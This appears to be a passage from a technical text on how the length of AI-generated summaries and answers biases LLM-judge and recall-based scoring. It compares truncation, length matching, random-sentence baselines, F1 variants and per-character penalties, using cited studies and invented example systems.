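The most relevant data come from *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Two small models gave feedback on 200 practice scenarios, with a maximum of 1,536 tokens per response. Of the 400 responses from two versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, 35 reached the maximum. Five judges graded all 400 on several qualities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. To grade completeness, they checked whether each response included the important points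 from a reference response.

| Judge | Completeness, cut off | Completeness, not cut off | Relevance, cut off | Relevance, not cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.607 | 0.990 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.914 | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.992 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.892 | 0.939 | 0.629 | 0.998 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.829 | 0.846 | 0.436 | 0.981 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.807 | 0.781 | 0.479 | 0.988 |

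Four of the judges gave the cut-off responses much lower grades for relevance, while Granite-4.2-30B gave the two groups nearly the same grades. The differences in completeness grades were small, at most 5.4 points out of 100, and GPT-6.1 Sol graded the cut-off responses 2.6 points higher. With only 35 cut-off responses and no confidence intervals, differences of that size could be due to chance.

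The study also can't show how judges react to a cut, because DeShong and colleagues didn't shorten finished responses. Nearly all the cut-off responses already contained their feedback, followed by repeated, unrelated or invented text up to the maximum length. The judges were probably reacting to that text. DeShong and colleagues treat GPT-6.1 Sol's higher completeness grades as a failure of the judge. I'm less sure, because if the feedback was complete before the runaway text began, the judge had no reason to grade completeness lower. A better experiment would cut complete summaries, some mid-sentence and some at the end of a sentence, and check whether the verdicts on the facts before the cut change.

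### Truncation that nobody announced

Evaluation software can also cut texts by accident. A model may reach its token limit while writing, the program that saves its answer may store only the beginning, or the program that calls the judge may shorten what it passes on. The judge then marks facts as missing even though the model stated them or was about to.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, found all of these risks in a test of 12 models on Indian financial regulation, and audited the last two. Token budgets ranged from 200 to 2,048, and one model had no explicit limit. The software saved only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters of each answer, depending on which script had produced it. Of the 4,128 answers judged, 554 (13 percent) were exactly as long as the limit allowed, which suggests the software had cut most of them. The share was 31 percent for Gemini 2.5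 Flash and 0.3 percent for two other models, so truncation affected some models more than others.

The judging program cut answers to 500 characters and reference answers to 300. Pall removed these limits and had the judge reconsider the 449 cases in which they had cut text. The judge changed its verdict in 52 of them (12 percent), accepting 19 answers it had rejected and rejecting 33 it had accepted. New rejections may have outnumbered new acceptances because some answers went wrong near the end, or because the judge could now compare them with the full reference.

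Pall also reran 11 of the models with the same budget of 512 tokens and saved their complete answers. This time the score was string-matching accuracy, with no judge. Ten models' scores changed by at most 4.2 points. The eleventh, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, gained 10.6 points and rose from last place among the 11 to second.

The rerun doesn't support the conclusion that truncation had lowered DeepSeek's original score, because DeepSeek's new token budget was smaller than its original 2,048. Among the other ten models, those with more answers at the saving limit tended to gain less, though they should have gained more if lost text had lowered their scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most such answers, fell by 3.7 points. Five models also ran through a different service the second time. The changes therefore reflect the whole setup, and Pall doesn't attribute them to the token budget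 alone.

Truncation would remove more from summaries, which are longer than the answers in this test. A limit of 500 characters, or roughly 80 English words, would cut about a third of A's summary and four-fifths of C's. An evaluator can detect such cuts by looking for many texts of exactly the same length, and by logging whether each model finished by itself or ran out of tokens. Pall's original data didn't include how each model stopped, so nobody can tell how many of the first answers were already incomplete before the software saved them.

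## Comparing summaries of equal length

An evaluator can also use length matching, which leaves every summary whole and compares only summaries of about the same length. It doesn't penalize a summary for putting a key fact near the end, as truncation does, or require a model to write differently from usual, as a word limit does. But it discards most comparisons, and the ones that remain may not be typical.

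### Pairs of similar length

The simplest version takes two systems' summaries of the same document, with lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and keeps the pair only if

|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| / max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) ≤ δ

With a tolerance δ of 0.1, the evaluator can compare a 400-word summary with one of 360 words but not one of 350. The evaluator then counts how often each system has the higher recall, or averages the difference in recall. The average uses more of the data, because a count treats a lead of one key fact the same as a lead of six.

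Suppose systems B and C each summarize 100 documents, and C has the higher recall on 65 of them. The two summaries are within 10 percent of each other in length for only 20 documents, and C wins 9 of those. Its win rate falls from 65 to 45 percent, but 20 pairs are too few to show that its lead came from length. The standard error of a share p among n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 11 points here, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 23 to 67 percent, which includes the original 65 percent.

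C won 56 of the other 80 pairs, or 70 percent. The 25-point gap between the two groups has a standard error of about 12 points, so it is only suggestive. The evaluator would need about 100 matched pairs, and therefore about 500 documents, to reduce the standard error of the matched win rate to 5 points.

The choice of tolerance can change the result. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares two retrieval-augmented methods, GADMEC and Greedy, on questions in two fields. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs in which the judge preferred GADMEC.

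| Largest difference in length | Computer science | Materials science |
|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 44.8 | 54.8 |
| 100 characters | 50.9 | 58.7 |
| 200 characters | 50.0 | 56.1 |
| 400 characters | 53.3 | 56.3 |
| No restriction | 57.4 | 58.9 |

The researchers chose a tolerance of 200 characters before the analysis, so they couldn't pick the one that gave the most convenient answer. At that tolerance, GADMEC's lead in computer science disappears and its lead in materials science mostly remains. The researchers take this as a sign that the materials science lead depends less on length. That is plausible, but the interval for the matched materials science pairs runs from 46.4 to 65.2 percent, so those pairs alone don't establish a lead. A tighter tolerance isn't always better, because at 50 characters most of the computer science answers were too short to differ much in structure.

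In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) compared several models' summaries of 100 BBC news articles, written in response to specific requests, such as for a timeline. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2 models beat GPT-4, but their summaries were also much longer. To check this suspicious result, Liu and colleagues kept, for each model, only the fifth of the pairs closest in length. In these pairs, the three Llama 2 models won 29 to 38 percent of the comparisons and lost 50 to 52 percent. A newer version of GPT-4 still beat the old one, winning 50 percent and losing 30 percent, but on about 20 articles that is only ten wins to six.

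Keeping the fifth of pairs closest in length doesn't guarantee that the lengths are close. The smallest Llama 2 model's summaries were still 15 percent longer than GPT-4's in the remaining pairs. The rule also selected different articles for each opponent. GPT-4's summaries were 23 percent shorter than its overall average in the pairs with Mistral, but about average in the pairs with GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues warn that the results for different opponents are therefore not directly comparable.

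### Bins and baselines

Another option is to sort summaries into length bins, such as 0 to 200 words and 200 to 400 words, and compare systems within each bin. In their study of older metrics, Guo and Vosoughi used bins to control for the other two lengths, article and reference. They divided the data into ten groups by each length and averaged scores within each of the 100 combinations. Bins are easy to use, but they separate summaries of 199 and 201 words while treating summaries of 210 and 390 words as equally long.

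Hu and colleagues avoided discarding data by comparing every answer with a baseline answer of similar length. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares a model's answer with a baseline from GPT-4. They had GPT-4 write five baselines for each instruction, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words, and compared each answer with the baseline in its own range. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people and the GPT-4 judge preferred each of three kinds of GPT-4 answers to the baseline.

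| Answer requested | Ordinary baseline, people | Ordinary baseline, judge | Same-range baseline, people | Same-range baseline, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The judge's win rates differed from people's by 3.5 to 5.2 points with the ordinary baseline and by only about 1 point with baselines matched for length. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence that matching makes the evaluation more reliable. But matching changed people's own win rates by much more, from 10.8 to 29.6 percent for concise answers. It therefore removed a preference for longer answers that people shared with the judge. With matching, the win rates measure which answer is better for its length rather than which one people would rather have.

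Matched baselines also reduced the apparent benefit of training. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of TÜLU 2 before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The training made answers about 40 percent longer and raised win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points against the ordinary baseline, but by 3.2 to 7.0 points against the matched ones. Some of the original gain seems to have come from length. However, the longer answers often fell into a higher length range with a different baseline, so the scores before and after training were not all measured against the same one.

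For recall, an evaluator could have one baseline model summarize every document at several lengths, then subtract the recall of the baseline summary closest in length from the recall of each summary being tested. Every summary would stay in the comparison, but the result would depend on how well the baseline model writes at each length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a length can change its quality. A model that has to write 900 words about a simple document will probably pad, so long summaries would be compared with a weak baseline.

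### Choosing documents by reference length

Fang and colleagues controlled length when they selected their documents, so that it wouldn't affect their test of whether judges prefer machine-written summaries to human ones. They kept only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words. This left 286 of the 2,000 test articles in one collection and 276 of the 2,000 in the other, about 14 percent of the total. They then asked five models for summaries of around 100 words.

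Even so, the nine judges rarely chose the human summary, which suggests that they weren't simply rewarding length. But the filter controls the length of only the human summaries. The models that wrote the machine summaries were small, and Xiao and colleagues found that small models often miss a requested length by 30 words or more. An evaluator using this method should also measure the machine summaries and drop those that are too long or too short.

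The filter also helps a recall metric because references of similar length tend to contain similar numbers of key facts, so a 100-word summary has to cover about the same number for every document. But the results then apply only to documents that someone thought 100 words could cover, a restriction that Fang and colleagues acknowledge. A system that does badly on long, complicated documents could still score well because the test excludes them.

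### Comparison with random sentences

Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, kept all the summaries and compared each system with a very simple program writing at the same length. Many researchers had by then stopped setting word limits and switched from ROUGE recall to ROUGE F1, expecting its precision component to penalize long summaries. On a standard set of news articles, Sun and colleagues found that F1 rose steeply with length up to about 100 words and then began to fall. The 16 systems they compared wrote summaries averaging 43 to 85 words, a range in which F1 still rose with length.

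Sun and colleagues' program picks whole sentences from the article at random until it reaches the desired length. They averaged its F1 over ten runs and divided each system's F1 by the program's F1 at the same average length. A ratio of 1.40 means the system scores 40 percent higher than random sentences.

| System | Words | F1 | F1 of random sentences | Ratio | Rank by F1 | Rank by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
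| Bottom-up summarizer (Transformer version) | 53 | 0.410 | 0.266 | 1.541 | 2 | 1 |
| Extracted sentences, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 | 14 | 3 |
| Extracted sentences, uncompressed | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 | 3 | 6 |
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 | 4 | 11 |

Summaries made of random sentences gained 5 points out of 100 when their length increased from 43 to 85 words. After normalization, the compressed extracts rose from 14th place to 3rd, and the article's first three sentences, a baseline that many systems had failed to beat, dropped from 4th to 11th.

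The same idea works with a language-model judge. The evaluator gives the judge random extracts of each length along with the usual key facts, and the baseline then also picks up some of the judge's false credit for longer texts. But the evaluator still has to decide how to combine the two scores. Suppose random sentences from the source document have a recall r of 0.15 at 120 words and 0.40 at 400 words. The invented systems A and C then compare as follows:

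| | A (120 words) | C (400 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, R | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Recall of random sentences, r | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Ratio, R / r | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| Difference, R − r | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of the possible gain, (R − r) / (1 − r) | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A scores higher than C on the ratio, A and C tie on the difference, and C scores higher on the share of the possible gain. The ratio favors short summaries because r is small for them, while at 400 words even perfect recall would give a ratio of 2.5. Sun and colleagues note that short summaries can improve on the random baseline by a large percentage more easily than long ones.

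Guo and Vosoughi later tried this normalization on 14 metrics, and for 5 of them it made the ranking of systems agree less with human ratings. Those ratings were for coherence, so the test is weak evidence of whether the method improves a measure of content.

People's ratings also rise with length. Sun and colleagues showed people the opening sentences of news articles, up to limits of 50, 70, 90 and 110 words. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average informativeness rating rose from 4.13 at the 50-word limit to 5.22 at the 110-word limit. They proposed normalizing human ratings too.

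Wu and colleagues left the adjustment for length to the raters, telling them to judge how well each book summary used its length. This keeps every summary in the comparison, but each rater has to decide how much more a longer summary should contain.

### The summaries that drop out

B usually writes 240 words and C usually writes 400, so their summaries are within 10 percent of each other in length only when B writes much more than usual, C writes much less, or both. The documents where this happens may be unusual. C might write less when a document is short, and B might write 380 words when one is complicated. C's win rate on the 20 matched documents may therefore differ from its win rate on all 100 even if length has no effect on the scores.

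An evaluator can check for this by comparing the documents that stay with those that drop out, for instance in source length, topic and number of key facts. If the two groups differ, the evaluator can give more weight to the kinds of document that matching left underrepresented. This weighting works only if a few matched pairs of each kind remain.

Matching answers by length can't separate quality from length when the better answer is almost always longer. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which has answers of three quality levels for 30 tasks, the better answer was longer in 99.3 percent of the comparisons. The researchers therefore had answers rewritten to reverse the difference in length, and the same people judged the pairs again. The win rate of answers at the top quality level fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

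The paper models this by assuming that quality adds Q points to an even 50 percent both times, while length adds L points before the rewrite and subtracts L after it:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length had almost twice the effect of quality. But the calculation assumes that rewriting changed only the length. According to the paper, rewriting may also have changed the quality, and the longer originals may have contained more useful analysis.

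### When the model chooses the length

The length of a system's summaries depends partly on its ability. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) treats length as a mediator, meaning that the model affects length and length affects the judge's preference. Comparing answers of equal length removes this indirect effect. That makes sense if length only sways the judge, but with a recall metric, the comparison can also remove credit for key facts that the system found and reported.

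Suppose two more systems, D and E, search for material before they write. Each states 14 of 20 key facts in 400 words after a good search, and 8 in 200 words after a poor one. D searches well for half the documents and E for a quarter, so D's average recall is 0.55 and E's is 0.475. But whenever their summaries are equally long, they contain the same number of key facts, so the systems tie.

Length matching has removed D's whole advantage. This is the right result for an evaluator who wants to know which system writes better summaries of a given length, since the two are equally good. But D will still give users more of the key facts, and the matched scores don't show this.

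### Two controls and two leaders

The clearest case of two length controls disagreeing comes from *RubricAtlas*, the study of Chinese financial research. Wang and colleagues ranked ten agents by average completeness and then controlled for length by both regression and matching. For matching, they compared reports on the same task that were within 20 percent of each other in length. This gave 1,607 pairs, about 36 percent of the roughly 4,400 that ten agents and 98 tasks allow. They report matched win rates for three of the agents:

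| Agent | Average score, DeepSeek judge | Average score, GPT-6-luna judge | Win rate in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 50.6 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5 | 49.6 | 60% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 55.5 | 47.6 | 54% |

Claude ranked first with both judges in the main results, and it stayed first when Wang and colleagues used regression to adjust the scores for length. After adjustment, Mimo-V2.6-Pro came second with the DeepSeek judge and GLM came second with GPT-6-luna. Kendall's τ between the adjusted and main rankings was 0.73 with DeepSeek and 0.87 with GPT-6-luna. But in pairs of summaries matched for length, Claude won only slightly more often than it lost. GLM did better, as did Doubao, which ranked seventh in the main results with the DeepSeek judge.

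Part of the disagreement could be chance. The interval for Claude's lead over GLM in the main ranking is −0.7 to 4.7 points with one judge and −1.4 to 3.4 with the other. The average agent appears in about 320 matched pairs, which gives its win rate a standard error of at least 3 points. Claude may have had fewer pairs because it wrote the longest reports. Wang and colleagues describe the order of the three win rates as unresolved.

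Regression uses all 980 reports to estimate the average score each agent would get at a common length, assuming that length has the same effect for every agent. Matching doesn't require that assumption, but it leaves out most of the pairs. Its win rate also doesn't reflect the size of each win or loss, so an agent that often loses by 1 point and sometimes wins by 15 can have a high average score and a mediocre win rate.

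The agents may also have faced different opponents. Claude's reports would rarely have matched the length of those by Kimi K3, which wrote the shortest reports and ranked eighth, so Claude would have missed some easy wins. Suppose Claude and GLM are equally good, and each beats strong opponents 50 percent of the time and weak ones 75 percent. If weak opponents make up 8 percent of Claude's matched pairs and 40 percent of GLM's, Claude wins 52 percent and GLM wins 60 percent, as in the table.

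The actual difference in opponents was probably smaller. GLM fell behind Mimo-V2.6-Pro when Wang and colleagues adjusted the DeepSeek scores for length, so GLM's reports must have been longer than Mimo's, and it may not have been paired with many agents that wrote short reports either. The remaining differences in length don't explain Claude's low win rate, because Claude's report would usually have been the longer of the pair, which should have helped it.

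Wang and colleagues say that the two methods don't give "a single corrected ranking". A fairer matched comparison would calculate each agent's win rate against each opponent separately and weight all opponents equally. To decide between Claude and GLM, an evaluator could compare them directly on tasks where their reports have similar lengths. But if 36 percent of the 98 tasks qualified, there would be only about 35 pairs, and the standard error would be more than 8 points, as large as the gap between the two agents' matched win rates.

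## Adjusting the score for length

Length matching leaves each summary whole but discards most of the comparisons. An evaluator can keep both the whole summaries and all the comparisons by letting systems write at any length, scoring every summary, and adjusting the scores for length. One way is to combine recall with a second measure that tends to fall as a summary grows. Another is to subtract points for length, at a rate the evaluator chooses or estimates from data. In the invented example, these methods can put A, B or C first, even though the summaries and verdicts stay the same.

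### Telling the judge to ignore length

The simplest change is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the judge not to favor longer text. This could help a judge that gives an overall grade or picks the better of two summaries, because it must weigh how much detail matters. A judge that checks summaries against a list of key facts has less room for judgment. Summary C states 14 of the 20 key facts and summary A states 9, so a judge that ignored length perfectly would still report 14 and 9. It could lower C's score only by marking facts that are in the text as missing.

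The instruction is also a poor remedy for false credit. Judges mostly credit an absent fact because the summary contains something close to it, and a judge may make this mistake without any length bias. Telling the judge to credit a fact only if the summary states every part of it addresses the mistake more directly. But a stricter judge may also reject some facts that the summary states in other words, so the evaluator would need to recheck both kinds of error.

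### Recall and precision together

F1 is the best-known way to penalize extra text. The table shows F1 for the three invented systems, along with a version that uses factual precision, the share of a summary's claims that the source document supports. In this example, the source supports all 12 of A's claims, 19 of B's 20 and 30 of C's 32.

| System (invented) | Recall | Precision | F1 | Factual precision | F1 with factual precision |
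|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Ordinary F1 ranks B first and C last. With factual precision, C is first again, because most of what it added was true. Ordinary precision counts all 18 of C's unlisted claims against it. The list defines what the summary should contain, so a true claim outside it lowers precision as much as an invented one. Factual precision penalizes only the claims that the source doesn't support, so it measures accuracy but controls length only weakly.

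It is easier to see how F1 treats an extra claim after rewriting the formula. If m claims match a key fact, each a different one, n is the number of claims in the summary and N is the number of key facts on the list, then with equal weights

F1 = 2m / (n + N)

Adding a claim raises the denominator of F1 by 1, and it raises the numerator by 2 if the claim matches a new key fact. On average, the added claim raises F1 if its chance of matching is greater than half the current F1. B has an F1 of 0.60, so it gains from any claim with more than a 30 percent chance of matching. B makes 8 more claims than A and matches 3 more facts, a rate of 38 percent, and its F1 is higher than A's. C makes 12 more claims than B and matches only 2 more facts, a rate of 17 percent, and its F1 is lower than B's.

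F1 therefore limits the number of claims in a summary, and it limits length only when extra words add claims. A sentence saying that several factors deserve attention makes a summary longer, but a program that extracts claims may find none in it. F1 also depends on how finely the program splits the text. If it divided C's summary into 40 claims instead of 32, with the same 14 matches, C's F1 would fall from 0.54 to 0.47.

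The fairness of F1 depends mostly on how complete the list is. If experts have written down everything that belongs in the summary, a claim outside the list is probably a digression. But many claims outside a list drawn from a single reference may be useful material that the reference left out.

Factual precision has a similar weakness when the evidence is incomplete. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, collected reference facts from web searches and other sources, then measured both recall of those facts and the share of each model's claims that the retrieved documents supported. Two of the six models they tested show the trade-off on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers:

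| Model | Claims per reference fact | Recall | Factual precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 44.4 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 36.8 |

Gemini made over 50% more claims than GPT-4o-mini, but its recall was less than 2 points higher. It had the highest recall of the six models and the lowest precision. Jafari and colleagues saw no clear trade-off between recall and precision among the other models, so a longer answer doesn't necessarily contain a larger share of unsupported claims.

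The precision figures are low mainly because the most common verdict was that the retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted a claim. The documents contradicted only a small share of the claims. Some of the unconfirmed claims may be true, and a model that writes more is likely to make more claims that a limited search can't confirm. Factual precision can therefore penalize length for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

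### Free length and capped credit

Before language models could extract claims, TREC's question-answering track used length as a stand-in for the number of claims in an answer. Each answer earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every nugget it contained. Precision was 1 if the answer fit within its allowance, and otherwise

P = allowance / length

The track then combined precision and recall in a version of F1 that can favor one of them:

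F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is ordinary F1. From 2004 the track set β to 3, which gives recall much more weight. The table applies the rule to the invented systems, assuming five characters per word, not counting spaces.

| System (invented) | Length | Allowance | Precision | F, β = 3 | F, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 900 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| B | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
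| C | 2,000 | 1,400 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

C exceeds its allowance by 600 characters and still scores highest at TREC's setting, but B scores highest if precision and recall count equally. The allowance penalizes wordy filler, which F1 based on claims can miss. It doesn't change the score of a summary under the limit, so A gains nothing from using only two-thirds of its allowance. But 100 characters is generous for a date and tight for a court's reasoning, so the allowance is easier to meet on some topics than on others.

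F1@K limits the reward for length in another way, by capping it. It has no list of key facts. Instead, the evaluator sets a target number of facts, K, and computes recall from the number S of supported claims:

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of this recall and factual precision. Once an answer has K supported claims, a writer has no reason to continue, because another true claim would not raise recall and a false one would lower precision.

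The ranking can depend on the target. With K = 12, A, B and C score 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97, and A is first because it has enough claims and no errors. With K = 20, they score 0.75, 0.95 and 0.97, and C is first. According to Jafari and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2024) set the target to the median number of claims that a group of models produced. Adding a few models that write long answers could therefore raise the target. Jafari and colleagues object that model behavior can't show how many facts a good answer needs, because that also depends on the question and on how much detail the reader wants.

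When a metric counts supported claims without a list of important facts, twenty true but trivial statements earn the same recall at K as the twenty most important facts in the document. The cap removes the incentive to write more than K claims, but it doesn't reward choosing important ones.

### A charge per character

The most direct adjustment subtracts points for each unit of length. If s is the original score, ℓ the length of the text, ℓ₀ a length that costs nothing and c the charge per unit, then

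adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − ℓ₀)

A text shorter than ℓ₀ gains points. OpenAI uses this rule for HealthBench, the medical test scored with physicians' criteria, and for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from conversations with clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on the model's pre-release tests, explains that developers can artificially raise scores by making answers longer. It sets ℓ₀ at 2,000 characters, roughly 330 English words, and uses a different length penalty for each version of the test. The table shows the scores of four Instant models, out of 100, before and after adjustment.

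| Test | Charge per 1,000 characters | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5.98 | 50.8 → 49.6 | 51.5 → 50.6 | 47.9 → 49.6 | 50.9 → 51.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | 7.84 | 23.0 → 21.6 | 23.5 → 23.3 | 17.8 → 20.2 | 21.3 → 22.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.40 | 95.3 → 95.2 | 94.9 → 94.9 | 94.5 → 94.6 | 94.6 → 94.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 2.94 | 40.4 → 37.6 | 38.3 → 35.7 | 33.8 → 32.9 | 40.7 → 38.4 |

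The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 Instant from second to first on HealthBench and from third to second on HealthBench Hard. The order on the other two tests stays the same. GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer answers than GPT-5.3 Instant on all four tests, so the adjustment reduces its improvement over that model, from 3.0 points to 1.8 on HealthBench.

The length penalty on HealthBench Hard is almost twenty times the penalty on HealthBench Consensus. OpenAI estimated the penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings. The models already score about 95 on Consensus, so longer answers have few points left to gain there. The penalty therefore depends on the test and on how well models do on it, and a rate estimated from one set of documents and key facts could be badly wrong for another.

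When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rubric rewards, as described earlier, its HealthBench answers grew by 1,377 characters. At the HealthBench rate of 5.98 points per 1,000 characters, the length adjustment would subtract 8.2 points for that growth. Satisfaction of presence criteria rose by 8.7 points over the same period. The two figures aren't on quite the same scale, because the HealthBench score also includes criteria that an answer meets by avoiding something. Still, the adjustment would probably have removed most of the apparent improvement.

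### Straight lines and curves

Recall usually rises less with each added word as the text gets longer, so a constant penalty per character doesn't match its growth. Suppose each doubling of length adds 5 points, which is within the range that *RubricAtlas* reports. The table compares this gain with the HealthBench Professional penalty.

| Length in characters | Gain relative to 2,000 characters | Charge |
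|---|---|---|
| 500 | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| 1,000 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| 4,000 | +5.0 | +5.9 |
| 8,000 | +10.0 | +17.6 |

Between 1,000 and 4,000 characters, the linear adjustment is fairly close to the actual effect of length on the score. Outside that range, it restores less than half of the score that a 500-character answer loses by being short, and subtracts far more than an 8,000-character answer gains by being long. A straight line is a reasonable approximation for answers of similar length, but an evaluator shouldn't extend it to a system that writes four times as much as the rest. A penalty based on the logarithm of length would fit this pattern better.

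The credit for short answers also needs a limit. Under the formula, empty answers on HealthBench Hard would score 0 before adjustment and 15.7 after it, almost as high as GPT-5.3 Instant's unadjusted score. A more realistic problem is that the same credit rewards very short answers that omit most of what a clinician needs. An evaluator can avoid this by deducting points for length above ℓ₀ and giving no credit for length below it.

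### Writing to the rule

Developers adjust their systems to a published length penalty. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) built a system in which several AI agents search for evidence on a medical question, reason about the case, write the answer and check it. They tested it on HealthBench Professional and then tuned the length of its answers to the benchmark's scoring rule.

In Cruz and Rey-Blanco's earlier results, answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged a rubric score of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. But the rule deducted 0.059 for 2,000 extra characters, about twice the difference. Answers below 2,000 characters averaged only 0.47, which they attribute to missing facts. So they told the writing agent to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and the checking agent to trim anything longer. The agents could cut transitions, preambles and headings,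 but had to keep drug doses, thresholds and warning signs.

The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score with GPT-5.4 as the judge rose from 0.6166 to 0.6272. At those average lengths, the length penalty fell by 0.047, from 0.070 to 0.023, which more than accounts for the 0.011 gain in score. If both scores include the penalty, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco's explanation implies, the shorter answers lost about 0.036 in rubric credit. The cuts apparently removed some content that earned rubric credit, despite the instruction to keep it.

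The net gain is also well within the score's uncertainty, since Cruz and Rey-Blanco give a standard error of about 0.023. The scores from a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, are inconclusive because the results by version show a fall from 0.6771 to 0.6585, but a footnote describes the same change as a rise.

Whether this is gaming depends on what clinicians want. The rule was meant to discourage unnecessarily long answers, and it did make answers shorter. If a busy clinician would give up a few rubric points for an answer a third shorter, the developers improved their product. We can't tell from the scores alone, because they include the benefit of brevity only through the length penalty.

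A length penalty effectively sets a preferred length. On the recall curve with q = 0.04, adding a sentence to a summary of n sentences raises recall by 0.04 × 0.96ⁿ, so without a penalty a longer summary always scores higher. If sentences have 20 words and the penalty is 0.05 per 100 words, each sentence subtracts 0.01, and the adjusted score peaks at 34 sentences, or 680 words. Doubling the penalty cuts the best length to 17 sentences.

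### Estimating the charge

An evaluator can measure how much length raises a score by asking the same model for the same content at different lengths. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, using a Chinese-language test that scores answers against physicians' weighted criteria. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max to interpret cases concisely, in the usual way, or in detail. Median answer length rose from about 506 characters for concise requests to 1,905 for detailed ones with DeepSeek, and from 824 to 2,519 with Qwen.

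Zhao and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the average scores and lengths for each model and type of case. The slopes, in points out of 100 per 1,000 characters, were:

| Type of case | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Short scenario with an explicit question | 7.9 (5.6 to 10.4) | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.0) |
| Full laboratory report | 5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) | 5.7 (3.3 to 8.3) |

The length penalty was 5.75 points, the average of the four slopes. It isn't directly comparable to the 5.98-point penalty in OpenAI's HealthBench, because Chinese characters carry more meaning than English letters. The penalty was zero at the median length for each type of case, which was 1,151 characters for the scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports.

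With this length adjustment, all ten systems kept their order on the laboratory reports. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, stayed first, but its lead over the medical model Baichuan-M4 shrank from 7.3 points to 3.8. On the scenarios, Kimi-K3 passed Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro for second place, as Kimi's score rose from 44.2 to 45.6 and Doubao's fell from 45.3 to 40.7.

Doubao started only 1.1 points ahead, so a length penalty of roughly 1 point per 1,000 characters would have been enough to reverse the order. Even the lowest slope in the table is well above that, so this result doesn't depend much on which of the two models produced the estimate. OpenEvidence would keep its lead on the laboratory reports until the penalty was about twice as large. Calculating the penalty at which each pair of systems changes places is more informative than reporting one adjusted ranking, because the estimated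 penalty is always uncertain.

A more serious problem is that the slope mixes the effects of length and content, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because a model asked for detail writes more words and also includes more facts. OpenAI's verbosity settings raise the same problem. Zhao and colleagues estimated their slope on two systems and applied it to ten, and they present the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis that does not remove the influence of length.

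Prompting one model to write at different lengths is still better than comparing models that differ in verbosity, because it holds the writer's ability constant. But padding is the better test for an evaluator who wants to remove only undeserved credit. A length penalty based on the padding experiment in *RubricAtlas* would be very small, because filler had no detectable effect there. The penalty would be considerably larger if it were based on verbosity prompts, because it would also remove credit for the key facts that the longer text contains.

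### Regression and other statistical corrections

Evaluators can also estimate the effect of length from existing scores, as *RubricAtlas* did with regression, and subtract it from each score. But this attributes to length the effects of anything that varies with it, such as a productive search for material.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* applied the idea to judges that choose between two answers. Its regression predicts the judge's choice from the two models, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the answers. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimated win rate for answers of equal length. Each model has its own length effect, which levels off when the difference becomes very large, so the method avoids two weaknesses of a single penalty per character. Zhao and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their correction.

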